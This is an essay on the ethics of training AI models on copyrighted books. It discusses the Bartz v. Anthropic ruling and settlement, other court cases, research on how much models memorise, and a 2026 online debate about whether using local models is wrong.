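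A higher court in Hamburg rejected Kneschke's appeal in December 2025. It held that LAION could also rely on a broader exception, which companies can use too unless the copyright owner opts out. The stock agency's site had stated its ban plainly, but in ordinary prose, and Kneschke hadn't shown that software could recognise such a ban in 2021, when LAION downloaded the photograph.

The German courts ruled on the making of the dataset and did not decide whether a company could train on the pictures. LAION's list contained only links, so anyone who used it had to download the pictures again.

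Much of the law against scraping binds only the scraper. A site's terms of use are a contract with whoever accepts them, and laws on computer misuse punish people who break into systems. If a nonprofit breaks a site's terms and gives the pages to a company, the company has not broken a contract with the site. But under copyright law, anyone who makes a further copy needs permission or a legal exception, even if they got the work from someone else.

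Thomson Reuters refused to let Ross Intelligence, a startup, train its legal search tool on Westlaw, a legal database Thomson Reuters owns. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), Ross then got its training data from another company, LegalEase, which supplied memos based on Westlaw's headnotes (short summaries of points of law). In September 2026 a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, still upheld a ruling that Ross had infringed copyright. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first US appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use.

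### The ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*

The best-known legal version of the acquisition view is Judge William Alsup's June 2025 order in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*. American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on its market.

Anthropic argued that it had copied the books for a single use, training. If Alsup had agreed, a good enough purpose might have excused everything done to achieve it. Alsup instead considered the training copies, the scans and the pirated library separately, and reached very different conclusions about them.

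| Factor | Copies used in training | Bought books, scanned | Pirated library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | For Anthropic | Strongly for Anthropic | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Slightly against | Against |
| Amount copied | For Anthropic | For Anthropic | Against |
| Effect on the market | For Anthropic | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

On training, the authors had argued that teaching Claude to write was like teaching a person to write, and that they were entitled to forbid it. Alsup drew the opposite conclusion from the comparison, because people "may need to pay for getting their hands on a text" but don't have to pay again each time they remember it or draw on it. The authors also feared a flood of competing books. Alsup replied that teaching schoolchildren to write well would have the same effect, and that copyright doesn't protect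 authors from competition. He added that the case would have been different if the authors had alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies.

The scanning was fair for the narrower reason that Anthropic owned the paper books, was entitled to keep them, and replaced each one with a digital file that took up less space and was easier to search. It did not share the files outside the company.

That excuse did not apply to the pirated library. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer had conceded that a research purpose doesn't let you take any textbook you want. Alsup agreed, and wrote that a person who copies a textbook from a pirate site "has infringed already, full stop". Anthropic had kept the pirated books even after deciding not to train on them, so it could hardly say that it took them only for training. Each pirated book also replaced a copy that Anthropic could have bought. Anthropic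 suggested that one lost sale was too small to count, but courts must consider what would happen if everyone could do the same, and publishing would probably collapse.

That last argument works as well in ethics as in law. It explains why piracy is wrong even if a particular author loses only a few dollars, and it doesn't depend on whether authors have a right to forbid training on their work.

However, the order left open whether a company could ever justify pirating a book that it could have bought, if it trained on the book and deleted it at once. Alsup doubted it, but didn't need to decide because Anthropic had kept everything. Two days later, in the case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria reasoned that downloading books for a transformative use was itself transformative. The two judges, who worked in the same courthouse, disagreed about whether a good enough purpose can justify a bad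 way of getting the books.

In the order, Alsup also didn't condemn the training of models on pirated books. He found that the training copies were fair use even though Anthropic had trained some models on parts of the pirated collections. He treated the piracy as a separate wrong and sent it to trial.

### What Anthropic paid and what it had to destroy

The trial never took place because Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. A different judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). This is about $3,000 per book, four times the legal minimum of $750 for ordinary infringement and far below the maximum of $150,000. The money goes to each book's copyright owners, so many authors will share it with a publisher.

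Anthropic had pirated over seven million files, but the settlement covers only 482,460 works. Publishers Weekly's *Anthropic Agrees to Pay $1.5 Billion to Settle Copyright Lawsuit* explains that many of the files were duplicates or not books, and that owners had never registered many other titles with the US Copyright Office. Owners filed claims for 440,490 works, or 91.3%, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), whereas by some estimates fewer than one in ten people take part in a typical class action. The official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website said in November 2026 that the first payments, about 70% of each award, were expected to go out in the week of 23 November.

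Anthropic also had to destroy the files it had downloaded from Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies made from them, apart from anything it must keep for legal reasons. It had to do this within 30 days of final judgment and certify it in writing, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. It could keep its scans of books it had bought, as *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors' Class Action Lawsuit* notes. The settlement doesn't require Anthropic to destroy any model.

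These terms match the acquisition view closely. Anthropic paid compensation for the books it pirated, gave up those copies and kept the ones it bought. *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), from the authors' lawyers at Lieff Cabraser, stresses that the company got no licence for future training and that authors can still sue over anything a model produces. Someone who objected only to the piracy should find this a fairly good remedy, at least for the owners it covers. An author who never registered her book gets nothing from the fund, although she keeps her right to sue.

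The settlement also makes it harder to tell which models were trained on pirated books. Anthropic has stated that no part of Library Genesis or the Pirate Library Mirror was in the training data of any model it released commercially. This is compatible with Alsup's order, because companies train many models they never release. If this is true, most of the pirated library was not used to train the versions of Claude available to customers. But the statement doesn't mention Books3, which also included *The Lost Night*.

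### Other American cases

No higher court has decided whether Alsup was right to separate the pirated library from the training. Chhabria also ruled for the AI company, Meta, but mainly because the thirteen authors who sued had produced no evidence of harm to their market (PayAuthors, *Kadrey v. Meta*, 2026). Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, says Chhabria's position is that training is usually not fair use, and blames the result on poor lawyering.

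The remaining part of the case concerns how Meta obtained the books. The authors say that Meta distributed pirated books to other BitTorrent users while it was downloading them. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026), a judge ordered Meta in October 2026 to name everyone who had decided to download Library Genesis and Anna's Archive or to use BitTorrent to do so, and to explain how it had acquired nine terabytes of pirated data that it later deleted.

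The Ross ruling is from a higher court, but it has fairly little bearing on generative AI. Ross's tool found existing legal texts rather than writing new ones, and it competed directly with Westlaw. The appeals court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. Ross got its data from a supplier rather than a pirate site, so the ruling supports people who object to the use of works more than people who object only to piracy.

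The next important decision may come from New York, where OpenAI and its opponents have both asked a federal judge to decide the question of piracy. Sag argues, in a brief supporting neither side, that getting books from unsavoury sources isn't a separate use and that a judge should consider it only as part of the harm to the market. The Copyright Alliance wants knowing piracy to weigh heavily against fair use. If Sag is right, Alsup made a legal mistake in treating the library separately from the training. The separation could still make sense ethically, since people often judge how someone got a thing separately from what they did with it.

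### The books that Anthropic bought

Anthropic's purchases should satisfy anyone who objected only to the piracy, but they set off a separate dispute in 2026. By August, someone had urged the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, to investigate AI firms for destroying books, according to an Axios article that Sag cites. *Federal judge rules it's 'fair use' for Anthropic to destroy rare books* (Emmons, 2026), a Post Millennial article that circulated on forums, said that Anthropic would destroy any book, even the last copy in the world, and wanted only books published before 2022.

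The court's order confirms that Anthropic's contractors cut up and threw away millions of books. But it describes bulk purchases from major distributors and retailers, and mentions no rare books or last copies. It also contradicts the claim about dates, because the scanned books included Bartz's *The Spare Room*, published in 2023. The authors complained that Anthropic had changed their books from print to digital, whereas Emmons writes that they sued over the destruction.

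Another of Emmons's claims is better founded. The article quotes Anthropic as saying in 2024, "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this," so the company evidently expected people to object. The Washington Post reported in January 2026 that the sentence came from an internal planning document that the court had unsealed.

It is less clear what they object to. Publishers pulp unsold paperbacks all the time, and one fewer used copy of *The Lost Night* makes little difference to anyone. Destroying the last copy of a book would be a serious loss, since the public couldn't read the scan in a private library. But the loss would fall on readers, and it would be just as bad if Anthropic had scanned the book for a purpose other than AI.

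Alsup counted the destruction of the books in Anthropic's favour because each file replaced a paper book, so the number of copies stayed the same. If Anthropic had kept the paper books, it would have had two copies after paying for one. People who hate to see books cut up may have a better complaint against a legal rule that makes cutting them up the safer choice. Google, by contrast, scanned books it had borrowed from libraries and returned them.

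Other critics object that nobody asked the authors for permission. In 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project. He sent "an email or two" to major publishers about licences, but let the conversations lapse and bought the books in bulk instead. An author who resents this is objecting to the training rather than the purchase, since she would have the same complaint if Anthropic had trained on a new copy that it bought at full price and kept on a shelf.

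The dispute over scanning suggests that fewer people hold the pure acquisition view than the outrage over piracy implied. Many people who condemned Anthropic for stealing books were also unhappy when it bought and scanned them. The view may still be right, but a company can't expect to satisfy its critics just by buying its books legally.

### Users of the finished model

On the acquisition view, people do nothing wrong by using a model trained on lawfully obtained copies. This would include a model trained on bought and scanned books, even if no author had agreed to the training. It would also include a model trained on open web pages, if Doctorow is right about scraping.

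People disagree about whether users of other models inherit any wrong. Meta could have bought the books in Books3 and trained much the same Llama model on them, and the woman with the laptop would have found the same typos. The piracy saved Meta money but affected the model no differently than purchased copies would have. Alsup's order fits this view, since he condemned the pirated library but not the training that drew on it.

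A critic can reply that Meta didn't buy the books. The model the woman downloaded came from pirated files, and she is enjoying a product that cost less to make because Meta did not pay for them. Whether enjoying it makes her responsible is much the same question as whether it is wrong to accept stolen goods. To blame her, the critic would also have to connect the pirated copies to the particular model on her laptop. That is possible for the first two versions of Llama because of what came out in court, but for most models nobody outside the company could do it.

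## The view that the wrong lies in the model itself

Some critics think there is something wrong with the model file itself, whoever made it and however its maker got the books it was trained on. They would object to Llama even if Meta had bought those books, while people who object only to piracy would not.

The view that the wrong lies in the model itself can mean at least three things. The storage claim is that the weights contain people's works, so everyone who has the model has copies that the creators never authorised. The competition claim is that the model takes work away from the people who made its training data. The necessity claim is that nobody can build a capable model without using the work of some people who refused, so no capable model could be free of this wrong. A critic can accept one of these claims and reject the others, and they rest on very different evidence.

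### How researchers measure memorisation

A novel has no labelled place in a model's weights, so researchers check for one by giving the model the start of a passage and seeing whether it produces the rest. In the standard test, they take 100 tokens from a book, prompt the model with the first 50, and count a success if it produces the next 50 exactly.

A single attempt can mislead, because the choice of each word is partly random. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) therefore calculated the probability of the correct continuation by multiplying the probabilities that the model gave to each of its 50 tokens. If every token had a 70% chance, as "right" did after "Instead of turning left, she turned", the model would produce the passage about once in 56 million attempts. At 98% per token, it would do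 so more than a third of the time. Prose is full of words that are hard to guess, so a high probability for the whole passage almost always means that the model has memorised it. Cooper and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

The researchers repeated the calculation throughout each book, moving forward ten characters at a time. *The Great Gatsby* alone produced about 27,000 overlapping passages. They tested 200 books from Books3 on 14 open-weight models. Half were a random sample, and the rest included popular titles, obscure ones and books by the authors who sued Meta.

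To check that the method wasn't counting lucky guesses as memory, they also ran it on text that the models could not have seen. Emily Henry's novel *Great Big Beautiful Life* came out in 2025, after Meta had collected the data for Llama 3.1. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold for counting as memorized, and the most likely one had about a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of being reproduced.

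Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. But Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights, had memorised nearly all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The researchers extracted almost all of *Harry Potter* from it, starting from the book's first few words. The model had memorised far less of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, the first-named author in the lawsuit against Meta. The table gives the share of each book that falls in passages a model would complete correctly at least 1% or at least 50% of the time. Pythia 12B is a smaller research model, also trained on Books3.

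| Model | *Harry Potter*, at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised an average of only about 0.6% across random passages from Books3, but that average obscures the fact that it had memorised *1984*. Both sides in the lawsuits can therefore quote accurate figures. A company can cite the average to argue that memorisation is a rare bug, while plaintiffs can cite the result for *1984*.

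Newer work suggests that exact matching misses some memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) also counts passages that are nearly right. In one example, the model had no chance of reproducing a passage exactly but an 86% chance of producing it with at most five small changes. Commercial services can also reproduce large parts of books. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues got 76.8% of *Harry Potter* from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 with a plain request, though most of their experiments with other books recovered 10% or less.

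The storage claim is true of some books in some models. It is strong for J. K. Rowling but weak for Kadrey, and Andrea Bartz would have to test *The Lost Night* on each model to find out whether that model has memorised it. Cooper and colleagues found that the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights had memorised far less than the 70B version, which takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, too much for most laptops. The woman who checks her essay for typos is more likely to have something like the smaller one.

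### Munich and London

In November 2025, two European courts considered within a week of each other whether a model holds copies, and they gave opposite answers.

In the Munich case, GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT produced the lyrics of nine German songs in answer to requests as simple as asking for a song's chorus. The Munich Regional Court held that the model physically contained the lyrics and that this was a reproduction under copyright law, according to the Council of Europe's European Audiovisual Observatory (2026). OpenAI had argued that GEMA needed to identify the specific data in the model that made up each song. The court disagreed because the lyrics were too long and complex to have come out by coincidence and it was enough that a user could get them out again, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional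 Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*.

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion. The judge, Joanna Smith, found that the model's weights "do not store an infringing copy" (quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory).

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Tobitt (2025) reported in Press Gazette that Getty had withdrawn its complaint about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. According to William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty also never argued that Stable Diffusion stored its pictures. It argued that the model could be an "infringing copy" simply because making its weights would have infringed copyright. The London judge therefore never had to weigh the sort of evidence that GEMA gave the Munich court.

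Both rulings are under appeal. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the OpenAI case as pending before the higher court in Munich. In London, the Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026). Since that appeal concerns the meaning of "infringing copy", the judges could side with Getty without finding that the model contains any photographs.

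The Munich Regional Court repeated its view on 31 July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, a company whose software generates songs, over six musical works. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to JPEG pictures and MP3 recordings, which lose some detail in compression but are still copies. Suno argued that GEMA had provoked the outputs. According to Conventus Law, the court answered that entering the same prompt repeatedly doesn't steer a model, because the probabilities stay the same. This judgment isn't final either.

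American courts haven't settled whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect courts to find a copy only if the work is easy to extract. They call this result unsatisfying as policy but the most likely one under current law. Both are co-authors of the 2025 study of open-weight models, and Lemley has represented AI companies, including Meta and Anthropic, in some of these lawsuits.

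Whether people can extract a work from a model seems about the right test of whether the model itself wrongs the author. A model that reproduces *Harry Potter* for anyone who asks does roughly the job of a pirate library. If nobody can get a passage out, it is hard to say how its presence in the weights harms the author. People who know a novel by heart haven't wronged the novelist, though the comparison is imperfect because models can be copied and distributed.

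### Competition from the model

A model can harm a writer even if it has memorised none of her work. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria called this harm "market dilution". Copyright cases usually concern copies that replace the original, but Chhabria thought a model could also damage the market for a book by letting people produce rival books so quickly and cheaply that readers stop buying the original. For example, Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson would probably go on selling, but lesser-known biographies of Johnson might not, and then fewer people would write them. Chhabria also rejected Alsup's comparison with teaching schoolchildren to write, because teaching children doesn't enable one person to produce countless books.

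Chhabria expected this argument to win many cases. It failed in his own courtroom because the thirteen authors barely argued it, while Meta had an expert's analysis that found no effect on their sales. Szpunar (2026), an adviser to the EU's highest court, is more sceptical of the argument. His provisional view in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* is that letting developers train on works under the EU's exception for text and data mining does not unreasonably prejudice copyright owners.

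Evidence of lost income is patchy. In the University of Cambridge survey of British novelists, 39% said that generative AI had already reduced their income, often because they had lost the other writing work that supported their novels. These losses are self-reported, and a novelist's income can fall for many reasons. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) compared freelancers on an online marketplace before and after the release of ChatGPT. Those in the most exposed occupations, such as writing and editing, got about 2% fewer jobs a month than comparable freelancers in other fields and earned about 5% less. The study covers only the first months after the release, when the model was much weaker than today's. It also measures what happened to everyone in an occupation, whether or not their work was in the training data.

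Music is the clearest example of a flood of AI-generated work. The streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Yet these tracks made up only 1–3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent. The low share may owe a good deal to Deezer's decision to label AI tracks and leave them out of its recommendations, and another service might choose differently. It is therefore weak evidence that listeners don't want the music or that musicians have little to fear from it. Even with nobody listening, fraudulent streams can hurt musicians where a service pays artists from a shared pool, because each fake stream slightly reduces the money paid for real ones.

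Some buyers still pay for human work. AI tools generate images for free, as Gould (2026) notes in *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*, but in June 2026 Getty announced a deal to license its pictures to OpenAI. It is less clear how much of the money will reach photographers.

The storage and competition claims tend to protect different authors. Llama memorised *Harry Potter*, whose sales are in no danger from AI-written imitations. Chhabria worried that competition would hurt obscure authors, whose books models mostly don't memorise. A critic who makes both claims against "the model" may be unable to name a single author with a strong case on both.

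The competition claim also fits poorly with the view that the wrong lies in the model, because competition depends on how people use it. Using the model to publish forty romance novels a month competes with novelists in a way that using it to fix a typo does not. If diluting the market is wrong at all, the wrong lies mainly with publishing those novels and with the companies that sell the model for that purpose.

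### Whether anyone could build a capable model with consent

The necessity claim is more ambitious because it is meant to show that no company could have done better. A capable model needs more text than anyone could gather from willing authors. Some authors will always refuse, as the notices in their novels show, and a developer couldn't even find most of the others to ask them. So anyone who sets out to build such a model has decided in advance to override people's refusal. Anthropic and Meta could have avoided piracy by paying for books, but no developer, not even a well-meaning charity, could avoid overriding refusals. It follows that a user who wants a capable model can't switch to an innocent one, and that anyone who builds, sells or downloads one accepts that other people's refusal didn't count.

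All of this depends on the empirical premise that public-domain works, together with works whose owners would agree, are not enough to make a capable model. The critics' main allies on this point are AI companies. Ahmed and colleagues note that leading developers defend themselves in copyright cases partly by saying that they need copyrighted material to produce competitive models. Companies have a reason to say so, since a judge may be more lenient if they had no alternative.

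The companies' statement is also weaker than the premise. Copyrighted material includes works whose owners would willingly sell a licence, and "competitive" is a higher standard than "capable", since a model could be years behind the market leaders and still be able to find typos. Researchers have tested how well models perform when trained on licensed data. If they perform well enough, the necessity claim reduces to the view that the wrong lies in using works without agreement. The objection would then apply only to some models, and the critic would have to find out which ones.

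Even if the premise is true, it isn't enough to establish the conclusion. Governments sometimes flood valleys over residents' objections, and many people accept this when a city badly needs the water, the decision is public and the residents get compensation. Developers have a weaker case, since they made their decision in private and paid most authors nothing. But the valley example suggests that overriding a refusal isn't always wrong, and that a lot depends on who decides and on what terms.

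### "A model is only a tool"

A natural reply to all three claims is that a file can't wrong anyone, because it has no intentions and does nothing unless someone runs it. On this account, any harm comes from the people who build, sell or misuse the model. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* uses a legal version of this argument to criticize the first Munich ruling. It treats the model as a neutral tool and puts the main responsibility on the user who deliberately prompts it to produce song lyrics, but it also requires providers to take reasonable precautions, such as filters.

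The storage claim doesn't require models to be guilty, which the reply rightly says they can't be. Courts order people to destroy bootleg DVDs, as Cooper and colleagues point out, even though a DVD can't be guilty either. The critic objects that the model file contains something its holder has no right to copy or pass on. A photocopier is neutral because it comes empty, and it would be harder to call neutral if it were delivered with *Harry Potter* already inside. The prompts in the Munich case involved very little coaxing. In the Suno case, the court held the provider liable and not the user, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026).

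The reply is much stronger against the competition claim, since the same file can be used to flood a market or never affect it. It also has some force against the necessity claim. If overriding people's refusal was wrong, the developers did it, and calling the model wrongful amounts to saying that nobody should benefit from what they did. That may be true, but it has to be supported by an argument about benefiting from wrongs rather than by facts about the file.

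### Deleting the model

If the wrong lies in the model itself, compensation alone can't put things right while the model exists. The obvious remedy is to delete it. Cooper and colleagues think an American court could order the deletion of a model that is an infringing copy.

The Federal Trade Commission has already made companies delete models for other reasons. Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, used some customers' photos to develop face-recognition technology after misleading them about its use of face recognition. In 2021 the commission ordered it to delete the resulting models, along with photos from closed accounts. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, paid a $1.5 million penalty and agreed to destroy any algorithms built from data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

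These orders show that deletion is a practical remedy, but they are weaker support for the view that the wrong lies in the model. The complaint against Everalbum was about how it had treated its customers, and the commission made the company give up what it had gained. The commission didn't need to find that the company's models contained anyone's face. Someone who thinks the wrong lies in how developers obtained works could ask for the same remedy on the same grounds. The Anthropic settlement, by contrast, didn't require the company to delete its models.

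The Suno judgment comes closer to this view because the court objected to what was in the weights. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* (2026) describes an order to stop storing six songs inside the model and to stop offering that model in Germany. Since nobody can simply delete the songs from the weights, a complaint about them can take the whole product off the market, even for uses unrelated to those songs. Methods for making a trained model "unlearn" particular works would make the remedy more proportionate if they worked reliably.

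An order against a provider can at least shut down a closed service, but Meta can't recall the copies of Llama on people's laptops. If the claim that models store their training data is right, the remaining duty to delete falls on whoever has the model file.

### Working offline is no excuse

On the view that the wrong lies in the model, running it at home doesn't remove the objection, though people who do so often point out that they send the provider neither money nor data. If the weights contain a novel that the author never allowed anyone to copy, they still contain it when the computer is offline. The woman with the laptop may even be in a worse position than a subscriber to a closed service, because she has her own copy of the weights. The necessity claim also counts against her, since it applies to every capable model wherever it runs. Only the competition claim gives little reason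 to object to her use, because her typo check takes work from hardly anyone.

The storage claim condemns only models that have memorised works. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) similarly reads the Munich ruling as allowing training under the European exception for text and data mining, provided that it doesn't lead to memorisation. On this view, a small model that had memorised almost nothing would be almost unobjectionable, even if its developer had trained it on the whole of Books3. Someone who objects to the piracy or the training will find that far too lenient. But a critic who objects only to the model containing people's books has to accept it, and should probably advise the woman to download the smaller version.

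## The view that the wrong lies in the companies

Some people object to how AI companies treat workers, use electricity and water, and gather power, but regard the model itself as a tool like any other. If they are right, the woman who checks her essay offline should ask what Meta gains from her using Llama, and needn't worry about whether her version has memorised *Harry Potter*.

An argument between Cory Doctorow and some of his readers in 2026 turned largely on this view.

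### Doctorow's typo checker

In a February 2026 post marking six years of his blog, Pluralistic, Doctorow described how he publishes it. He sends each essay to several sites and an email list, and he reckoned that a typo takes ten times longer to fix at each stage. He can't fix an email once it has gone out, so he first checks the text with a model that runs on his laptop through Ollama. It catches three or four typos a day. About half of the errors it reports aren't errors, but he said this was still better than Google Docs' grammar checker.

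Doctorow expected some readers to call language models "fruits of the poisoned tree". The phrase comes from American criminal law, where courts often exclude evidence that police found through an illegal search. He called the objection purity culture and listed useful technologies with ugly histories. William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, was a racist. Slave labourers built Wernher von Braun's rockets for the Nazis, and descendants of those rockets launch satellites. Doctorow thought that refusing to run a model on your own laptop because you dislike Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was as foolish as rejecting those technologies.

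He recommended seizing technology from its makers instead. Programmers had done this to Microsoft. Office computers shared files through a Microsoft protocol, and the programmers worked out how it behaved and released free software, Samba, that did the same job.

Some of Doctorow's examples fit language models better than others. Shockley's racism played no part in how anyone makes a transistor, so people can despise his opinions and use his invention. The rockets are a closer match because the wrong was part of making them, as many critics think it was with language models. But a modern satellite launcher only descends from von Braun's rocket, whereas the model on Doctorow's laptop is the same one its developer trained.

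### What the critics were complaining about

Two days later, a German technology critic who writes as tante published a reply called *Acting ethically in an imperfect world*. The open-source programmer Hong Minhee then disagreed with both Doctorow and tante in *Acting materialistically in an imperfect world*, but agreed with tante that Doctorow had attacked a straw man by treating his critics' objections as complaints about Altman's character. According to Hong, the critics objected that AI companies use enormous amounts of electricity and water, collect training data without consent, exploit the people who label it, and damage shared resources such as open-source software.

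Brennan, in *An Open Letter to Cory Doctorow*, wrote much the same four days after the original post. Shockley's transistor isn't poisoning anyone's water today, but Brennan thinks generative AI is already harming the environment and its users' ability to think, and that the damage is growing. Brennan would accept a user who admitted these harms, weighed them and went ahead, and objected more to how Doctorow treated the critics than to his use of AI to check for typos.

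Giving up satellite television can't help von Braun's slaves, because the harm to them is past, but withdrawing support from a company that is still doing harm might make it do less. This difference counts against Doctorow only if his typo checking supports such a company.

tante also accused Doctorow of a double standard, and Hong agreed. Doctorow had refused to open an account on Bluesky, a social network, because of his principles, yet he called other people purists for refusing language models because of theirs. Hong describes his objection as one to the Bluesky company's central control. In the February post, Doctorow complained about its terms of service, which he said bind users permanently even if they move to another server. He was planning to run his own Bluesky server, and by July his blog listed a Bluesky profile.

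Doctorow can answer part of this charge. He refused a company's terms while looking for a way to use its technology without them, and running a model at home is a similar compromise. But he still turned down a useful service on principle for years, evidently without considering himself a purist, so he can hardly call it purity culture when someone else decides that a language model is unacceptable.

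In July 2026 he returned to the subject on Pluralistic because strangers kept telling him he was a bad person. Some said he was burning down the planet, and he answered that his chatbot used no more carbon than blurring a picture in an image editor. Others thought it would make him a worse writer. He published the versions of an essay from before and after the corrections to show them how little had changed, and pointed out that he had been overruling spellcheckers for decades. He repeated his defence of scraping to those who objected to copying people's works for analysis.

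He also urged readers to "hate the AI companies" for trying to impoverish creative workers, but not to side with the media companies. In his view, writers would be no better off if Altman paid the head of Warner for the right to train on its whole catalogue.

This reply deals well with the energy his own laptop uses. It doesn't mention data labellers, the subject of one of the main complaints on Hong's list, and it treats consent only as a question about copying. It would not have answered critics who had raised those two issues in February.

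### Hong's appeal to Marx

Hong thought that Doctorow and tante, though on opposite sides, were both making the mistake of asking whether the technology was morally acceptable. Karl Marx discussed a similar mistake in the first volume of *Capital*. English workers known as Luddites smashed the machines that were ruining them, and Marx wrote that it took time for workers to distinguish "between machinery and its employment by capital". Machines that could have shortened the working day had lengthened it because of who owned them and what the owners wanted from them.

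Hong would therefore ask who owns a language model, whose labour keeps it going, who gets the profits and whether any of this could change. In an essay from January 2026, which the blog post *Histomat of F/OSS* quotes, Hong wanted AI developers to train on code Hong had written, but objected to companies keeping the resulting models for themselves. Possible remedies include software licences that require developers to share their models, regulation that forces companies to release them, and models built with public money. tante had argued that reclaiming the technology was unrealistic, since a rival to the leading models would cost billions of dollars and use just as much energy. Hong answered that building a rival was only one of several ways to reclaim it.

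Hong also had a personal reason for resisting a blanket refusal. Korean is Hong's first language, and ordinary machine translation loses the finer points of an English essay. To follow tante's argument, Hong had to copy the essay by hand and paste it into a language model, because tante's website appeared to serve garbage text to software that collects text for such models.

Marx's distinction explains complaints about jobs and profits well, but it explains complaints about training data less well, because a loom contains nothing that belonged to the weavers. If a mill owner had built his looms from timber stolen from the weavers' cottages, the weavers would have had a complaint about the looms as well as the working hours, and giving the looms to the public wouldn't necessarily have settled it. Hong can offer Hong's own code for training, but can't make that decision for Andrea Bartz about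 her novel. Hong partly recognises the limits of the comparison, and judges image generators more harshly than language models because a generator that imitates a particular artist competes directly with that artist.

### Bowman's power argument

Bowman's *Against Vibes Part 2* (March 2026) gives the view its most careful defence. Bowman, who runs a research lab at the University of British Columbia, starts with a strict rule that people must not cause harm they could reasonably foresee and avoid, even for the sake of a larger benefit. So if using a model caused harm, the model's usefulness would not excuse it.

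Bowman applies the rule to four common complaints, and thinks that each fails as a reason not to use a model:

- Electricity isn't harmful in itself, and the damage depends on how a power company generates it.
- Copyright infringement can be illegal without hurting anyone.
- Sloppy output is the fault of whoever decides to use it.
- Employers lay people off, and one person's use of a model probably costs nobody a job.

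Three of these complaints become stronger when Bowman directs them at the industry. AI companies sometimes run data centres on carbon-heavy generators, or take scarce water from people who need it. They push AI into web search, customer service and police work even where the results are worse. They hope to replace skilled workers with cheaper output and so gain power over labour. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

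1. It is wrong to cause harm that you could avoid.
2. The AI industry gathers power at other people's expense and uses it to harm them.
3. Giving the industry more power therefore helps to cause harm, and is wrong if you could avoid it.
4. Some uses of a generative model give the industry no power.
5. Those uses aren't wrong, unless they cause harm in some other way.

The fourth step does most to protect users from blame. Bowman thinks that people empower the industry when they repeat its claims uncritically or help to spread its products through a workplace, but doubts that merely using a model does so, even with a subscription. In an addendum, however, Bowman acknowledges that usage figures may encourage investors to keep funding the companies, and finds this a "pretty compelling" reason to think that even mere use might be wrong. That reason doesn't apply to a model that sends no usage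 data to its maker. Bowman has "no qualms" about local models, although the ones Bowman had tried were "little more than toys".

Bowman says that all four complaints can become complaints about power, but never shows how this would work for copyright. One could argue that AI companies took people's books because they were strong enough to ignore the authors, which is a reasonable complaint about Meta or Anthropic. But that complaint wouldn't apply if a small, powerless charity trained a model on the same books, and a novelist whose copyright page forbids training would presumably still object. The power argument therefore doesn't capture her objection. Bowman doesn't seem to think much of the power argument either.

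### Electricity and water

The complaint about energy shows why it helps to separate the tool from the company. Suppose Doctorow's laptop draws 60 watts and takes a minute to check an essay. It would use one watt-hour, about as much as a 10-watt light bulb uses in six minutes. An objection to using that much energy would also apply to many household appliances.

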